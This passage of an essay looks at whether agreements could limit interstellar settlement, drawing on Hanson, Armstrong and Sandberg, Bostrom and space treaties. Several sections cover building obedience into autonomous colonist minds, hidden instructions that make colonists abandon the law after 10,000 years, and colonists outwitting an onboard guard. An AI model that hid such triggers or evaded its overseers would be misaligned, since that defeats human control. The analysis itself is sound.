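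These shares would take little from the major powers at the second level, so greed alone would be a poor reason to refuse them. But the founders would have to define "everybody". A universe divided into quadrillionths has room for a quadrillion claimants, and a population of eight billion would pass that number after 17 doublings. If every copy counted, a population that doubled monthly would use up the universe in a year and a half. The founders could count only people alive on a certain date and make each of them share with any copies. They could also set aside a reserve for minds that somebody else created, and limit how many could claim from it.

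Outsiders would also have to trust the club to hand over their shares. They have reason to doubt it, because the five recognised nuclear powers promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate towards disarmament and all still have nuclear weapons. Handing over distant stars would be even easier to postpone. The club could make its offer more believable by giving outsiders something immediately, such as hardware on their own territory and votes on any change to the cap. That would make it harder for the founders to cheat outsiders, but it would also give outsiders more to build on if they left.

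## Could an agreement hold back the settlement of space?

A club that promises distant stars to outsiders can keep its promise only if nobody else settles them first. A cap on the number of machines on Earth has a similar weakness, because a power could obey it at home and send a probe to another star to build as many as it liked. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled how colonists would behave if they raced for space with no agreement. He wanted to know what traces such a race would leave, since astronomers have found none. His model also helps to identify what an agreement would have to prevent.

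### What the frontier rewards

Hanson treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A colony lands at an oasis, grows, and launches "seeds", craft that can found further colonies. He assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that technology has stopped improving. He also assumes that colonists have different goals and are free to pursue them, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps them. He assumes too that the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

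Colonists choose how long to stay at an oasis, how far and how fast their seeds fly, and how much to spend on making each seed tough enough to survive dust and radiation. Where oases are still empty, a colony founds on average

*G* = *R*(*s*) / (*C* × *A*)

new colonies. Here *R*(*s*) is what it can spend on seeds after staying *s* years, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. If seeds fly a distance *x* at speed *v*, and landing takes no extra time, each generation lasts *T* = *s* + *x*/*v* years and the lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. The front belongs to whoever achieves the highest *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

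At the front, *G*, the number of surviving seeds per colony, settles at exactly 1, because a lineage with more than one could launch a little earlier, accept fewer survivors and pull ahead.

Suppose that oases are ten light years apart, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and one seed in 1,024 survives. A colony can launch one seed on arrival, and the number it can launch doubles with each year it stays. If a lineage leaves each oasis after ten years, it launches 1,024 seeds, one survives, and it advances ten light years every 30 years. If it stays for 20 years, it launches about a million seeds and founds about a thousand colonies, but each step takes 40 years. After 1,200 years, the faster lineage is 400 light years from home and has first choice of everything ahead, while the slower one has travelled only 300 light years but has far more colonies.

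This is why colonists use up resources for speed. Those at the front turn what they have into seeds, and nearly all the seeds die. They will also accept far fewer seeds if those seeds are tougher. Hanson finds that, if the danger is constant along the route, a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million that penetrate twice as well, or a thousand that penetrate four times as well.

In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of building civilizations that last. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Much matter would survive the race because it cannot support fast growth. Slower waves of colonists with different values might follow, he adds. The model does not include property rights or other coordination among colonies.

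### Would there be enough generations?

Selection of this kind needs many generations, but Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that there may be very few. They propose launching probes directly at distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star.

One plan for settling other galaxies starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines mine the planet and build mirrors around the Sun to power more mining. If each batch of material takes five years to process and put in place, the machines use up Mercury in about 31 years. The mirrors then power launchers that send probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself on arrival.

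| Engine used for braking | Speed, compared with light | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 percent | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80 percent | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99 percent | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The times were calculated by assuming that the launchers get all the energy the mirrors capture. Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram replicator, and the 500-ton figure comes from a cautious 1980 design. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their estimates of intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, probes would have trouble getting beyond the nearest galaxies.

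If the plan works, two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every star anyone will ever reach. Colonists would have little time to evolve to favour haste, and their founders could keep them much more alike. That considerably weakens Hanson's prediction and makes an agreement more urgent, because whoever controls the first launches might determine what happens in billions of galaxies. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

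### Four kinds of limit

| Agreement | What counts as a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Any launch towards another star | A secret early launch may win the race |
| Speed limit | Flying faster than the limit | Catching the offender is very expensive |
| Division into regions | Settling in somebody else's region | Neighbours may still race along their borders |
| Rules on what colonists may be | Launching colonists that need not obey | Inspectors have to understand their minds |

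A moratorium is the easiest agreement to check because inspectors don't have to measure a probe's speed or study its passengers. Waiting would also forfeit little territory. Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that a probe leaving now at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away. The expansion of the universe shrinks that radius by roughly one light year for each year of delay. A thousand-year moratorium would therefore put about one part in 5.5 million of the reachable volume permanently out of reach.

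Even powers that want to race may prefer to wait. Hanson finds that colonists who care only about staying at the front should not leave home in earnest until growth there slows. Sandberg (2018) adds in *Space races* that on a journey of a billion light years, travelling faster by one billionth of the speed of light would justify waiting a year.

Waiting to launch favours richer groups over poorer ones. If two groups can see each other's plans, the richer one can send equally heavy probes to the same places at higher speeds and arrive first everywhere. The poorer group may then do best by launching early and in secret.

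A weaker group could also take nearby resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. Its weaker rival would need 361 years to fly directly, but can arrive in 214 years if it settles nearby stars and uses their energy for the last leg. The stronger group could prevent this by doing the same, so a moratorium that covered only distant targets would leave the two groups racing for the nearest stars.

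A speed limit would let settlement begin but reward even modest cheating. If the limit is half the speed of light and one power travels at 80 percent, it will have settled a sphere 800 light years in radius when the others have reached 500. Its sphere will have about four times the volume of theirs, giving it first claim to about three quarters of everything within 800 light years.

In a mailing-list message, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) calls such people "sooners", after the settlers who sneaked into Oklahoma before the land rush of 1889. American officials could evict an Oklahoma sooner, but in Hanson's model the cost of catching one in space grows roughly exponentially with its lead. The police would have to be colonists already nearby.

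Dividing space into regions would give each power room to expand at its own pace. Hanson doubted that this would remove the pressure to expand quickly, because each power would still fear falling behind its neighbours. Wei Dai, a computer engineer in the same discussion, replied that the pressure might apply only at the borders. If two powers divided space in half, only about 1.5 percent of the volume within 1,000 light years of home would lie within ten light years of the border, so a race confined to that strip would waste little. Hanson expected the interiors to stay untouched only for a while. An ambitious power could also use its interior to prepare an attack.

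The powers could instead assign ownership of individual stars in advance, so that nobody would gain by arriving first. But they would have to enforce these property rights against colonists travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, which Hanson considers especially hard.

### Building the law into the colonists

Bostrom proposes rules on what colonists may be, in a footnote about how a singleton could enforce its laws across a galaxy. The singleton would:

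1. Postpone wide settlement until it had the technology to keep control of its colonists.
2. Give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey a set of basic laws.
3. Include a law that all the colonist's descendants, and any probes it builds, must have the same desire.
4. Require stricter checks on new colonists as technology improves, so that the probability of defection approaches zero.

The scheme is appealing because no police force has to cross the galaxy to enforce it. A colonist a thousand light years away obeys because it wants to, and it makes sure its successors will want to as well.

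The last step matters because the number of colonists grows. Suppose the founders send out 1,000 colonies, each of which founds 1,000 more, and each of those founds 1,000 more. If every colony has a one-in-a-million chance of producing colonists that do not obey, the billion colonies of the third generation will include about a thousand failures. To keep the total risk below 1 percent, the founders might allow 0.5 percent for the first generation, 0.25 percent for the second and 0.125 percent for the third.

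| Generation | New colonies | Permitted chance of failure for each |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Second | 1 million | 1 in 400 million |
| Third | 1 billion | 1 in 800 billion |

Each generation's checks have to be 2,000 times as reliable as the previous generation's. A falling failure rate isn't enough if the number of colonies grows faster than the rate falls.

Exact copying would help because the founders could test one mind and put it in every probe, although any flaw they missed would spread too. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible. He is less confident about what happens afterwards, because minds that learn, add abilities and form societies may change in ways nobody predicted. Banning all such change would produce a "fossilized" world that he thinks nobody should want. Elsewhere in the paper, he suggests that an upload could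 appoint a copy of its earlier self to supervise its changes and reverse any that went wrong. Colonists could use the same method, but the supervising copy would have to stay unchanged, perhaps for millions of years.

### Could independent powers share such a law?

Bostrom wrote his rules for a singleton, but independent powers could try to adopt them jointly. They would agree on a short law, which might forbid colonists to attack one another, exceed their allowance or build anything that would not obey the same law. Each power would design its own colonists, and the others would inspect them before launch. The colonists could otherwise pursue whatever their makers valued.

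The inspection would be as hard as approving a treaty bot. A power might hide an instruction that made its colonists abandon the law after 10,000 years, when nobody could recall them. The powers could reduce this risk by jointly designing the part of the colonists' minds that obeys the law, but they would also have to check that the rest of the mind could not get around it.

Under such an agreement, the founders on Earth would remain independent powers that could leave the treaty and defend themselves. Their colonists would be unable to want to leave. The colonies would live under a shared, self-enforcing law, which fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton. People who oppose a singleton because it might go wrong everywhere at once should also object to this arrangement, since a mistake in the basic law would spread with the colonists.

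A founder that resigned could also start launching colonists that were not bound by the law. The other powers would need to keep watching launches from the solar system until law-abiding colonists held most of the territory newcomers could use. If those law-abiding colonists then kept newcomers out by force, the founder's freedom to leave would be worth much less.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns of "galactic anarchy", in which everybody founds their own societies and nobody upholds the law between them, and suggests superintelligent surveillance on each probe. Each probe would carry its own enforcer because distance makes a central one far less practical in space than on Earth. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens.

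A guard on board would leave colonists freer than Bostrom's scheme would, because they could dislike the law as long as they obeyed it. But those who disliked it would have a strong reason to outwit the guard, and perhaps millions of years to try. Powers that did not trust one another might still prefer the guard, because they could build it together and put identical copies on everyone's probes without having to inspect each colonist's whole mind.

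### When one breach is enough

A colonist that escapes the rules can multiply. Suppose one leaves a colony ten light years from Earth and keeps flying directly away at 80 percent of the speed of light. News of the breach reaches Earth ten years later, and a pursuer leaves immediately at 99 percent. The pursuer catches the colonist after another 95 years, about 94 light years from Earth.

If the runaway instead stops at a star 20 light years beyond the colony, it arrives 25 years after the breach, and the pursuer arrives 15 years later. By then, a settlement that doubled yearly would have grown about 33,000-fold and could already have launched probes in every direction. Police stationed nearby could respond much sooner, but the agreement would then depend on reliable police everywhere.

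Some runaways could never be caught. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group could fly towards the edge of the reachable universe so fast that cosmic expansion would prevent pursuers who started later from catching it. Others could scatter so many probes that nobody could chase them all.

Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, conclude that competing groups will most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand in great numbers to claim resources. The dominant group might have to expand just to stop others from escaping, so an agreement meant to hold back settlement could require it instead. In the 2013 paper, Armstrong and Sandberg imagine that group filling most of the universe with "police probes" that have no other use for the places they occupy.

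Hanson has since argued that a civilization that permits any interstellar colonies gives up central control, because the colonies will be too far away to govern and their descendants will compete with one another and with the civilization that sent them. A government that wanted to keep control would therefore have to forbid them all permanently, and one successful escape would defeat the ban. Bostrom's scheme is meant to avoid this choice, but it works only if someone can make obedience last.

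Not every breach would succeed, however. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) simulates colonies that can each found only a limited number of others. Civilizations filled the simulated galaxy only if each settled planet led to at least about three more. Below that number, they died out or stalled. A runaway group with poor equipment might also die out or stall, so the founders should worry most about runaways with good replicators.

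### Newcomers from other stars

Even if all human powers kept an agreement, they could meet a civilization that did not know of it. Astronomers have asked the reverse question of whether older civilizations might have agreed to leave the Earth alone. Under this "zoo hypothesis", the first civilization in the galaxy could have set rules that all later ones adopted.

The astronomer Duncan Forgan's *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) tests the idea that civilizations across the galaxy could all keep an agreement not to contact Earth. In its simulations, a single culture usually failed to dominate the galaxy, even when there were few civilizations, because distant ones could develop for thousands of years before any message from the first arrived. An early civilization would have to survive for an extremely long time to influence all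 the others, and one civilization breaking the agreement would be enough to end it.

In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), Forgan simulated which civilizations would come into contact early enough to share a culture. For most settings, the galaxy contained several separate groups. A single club formed only if there were many civilizations, they lasted several million years on average, and they appeared no more than a few million years apart.

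Machines might limit expansion better than cultural influence. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that an early civilization could station probes throughout a region and program them to stop anyone else from building probes. The probes would already be in place when a young civilization arose, so it would not have to learn the rules from a distant founder. This works only if the probes keep following their program and can defeat newcomers who rebel.

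The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman hoped no enforcer would be needed. In *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), they claimed that prudent civilizations would forbid self-replicating probes, because these could multiply out of control and threaten everyone, including their makers. In a passage that Hanson quotes, they also argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons, so those that survive long enough to spread would be the least likely to conquer their neighbours.

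Prudence is a good reason for one civilization to ban replicators, but it can't be relied on to make all of them do so. An aggressive civilization with a firm government might survive its own weapons. Armstrong and Sandberg add that even a peaceful civilization may expand first because it fears that another will take the galaxies and use them against it. If Sagan and Newman are wrong about only one civilization in a million, that may be the one that others meet.

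### What states have already agreed

States have limited claims to remote territory before. They did so when nobody could yet make much use of it.

| Treaty | Main limits | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | No military bases, nuclear explosions or new territorial claims | Twelve founders, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and many states since |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | No national claims to territory, no nuclear weapons in orbit, no military bases on the Moon or planets | More than 110 states, including all the major space powers |
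| Moon Agreement (1979) | No ownership of resources in place, and a promise to create an international system for mining them | Fewer than 20 states, without the United States, Russia or China |

The Antarctic Treaty froze the territorial claims of seven states without requiring them to give the claims up, so each could say that it had conceded nothing. Neither superpower wanted the other to build bases in Antarctica, and nobody knew how to profit from the continent. The treaty's leading members can inspect any station at any time, and in 1991 they agreed to ban mining.

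When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, they were racing to the Moon and neither could be sure of winning. The treaty's ban on territorial claims protected whichever side came second. The treaty also makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising what their companies do in space, which could serve as the legal basis for a launch permit. But it does not restrict how many probes a state may send, how fast they fly or whether they can copy themselves, and a state can leave with a year's notice.

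The Moon Agreement was more demanding, because it would have made states share control over resources that might one day be valuable. In the United States, supporters of space settlement campaigned against it, and the government never signed. This fits the bargaining problem in other growth limits, where states readily give up what they can't yet use but become reluctant once they expect to profit from it.

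Anyone who wants limits on settlement therefore has a reason to negotiate early, and AI may shorten the time available. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists space governance among the problems that a rapid advance in AI could suddenly make urgent, and warns that whoever first claims resources in space may keep them. A guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, argues that because all humans still live on or just above one planet, they can agree on what should hold for all their descendants before they become too scattered to coordinate.

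Some writers want new institutions as well as new rules. *Brightening the skies* (Crawford 2022) proposes a World Space Agency and a federal government in response to the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who fears that expansion into space would bring war and oppression. An agency that only licensed launches could leave its members independent, but a federation strong enough to stop its members from launching might be hard to distinguish from a singleton.

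The easiest step now would be a moratorium on self-replicating probes leaving the solar system, with an agreed date for review. States would give up almost nothing by signing, because none of them can build such a probe. For the same reason, their willingness to sign would be weak evidence that they would comply later.

### Does distance favour the defender?

A power that could safely hold its own stars would need no agreement to limit copying there, and Sandberg gives one reason to think that it could. A civilization that can turn matter into energy could destroy its resources before an invader captured them. If an attacker uses 1 unit of resources to seize 10, it gains 9 if it captures them intact and loses 1 if the defender destroys them all. An invader that wanted only resources would stay at home if it believed the threat, but one that wanted the defender dead would not be deterred.

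Distance also helps the defender, because an attacker has to carry its weapons across light years and slow down if it wants to capture anything. But a defender gets little warning of a very fast attack. An attack launched from 100 light years away at 99 percent of the speed of light arrives about a year after the light from its launch, while one at 80 percent arrives 25 years after. An aggressor could also combine the energy of a thousand stars against a defender that has only one.

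Because of these doubts, the philosopher Émile Torres expects constant conflict among scattered civilizations that can neither trust nor police one another. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this view largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Nobody has tested any of the weapons involved, so both sides can only make educated guesses about the balance between attack and defence.

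Cosmic expansion will eventually create a barrier that no known technology can cross. Distant galaxies are moving apart at an increasing rate. After about 100 billion years, travel will be impossible between clusters that gravity does not bind to each other, so a civilization in one cluster will be safe from those in the others.

The clusters' isolation comes too late to stop the original race to settle them, and it doesn't protect neighbours within a cluster, since stars in the Milky Way, for example, will remain within reach of one another. Isolation will also protect whoever settled each cluster, even if they broke the rules to get there. If a runaway fills a cluster with poor copies of itself, nobody outside will be able to help them.

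Strong natural defences would still make an agreement easier in one way, because it would have to last only until every star had an owner who could defend it. In our galaxy, about 100,000 light years across, that would take at least tens of thousands of years. An agreement with a 1 in 100,000 risk of collapse each year would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting 100,000 years. No treaty between governments has lasted nearly that long, so the powers would probably have to build the limits into the colonists or their guards before launch.
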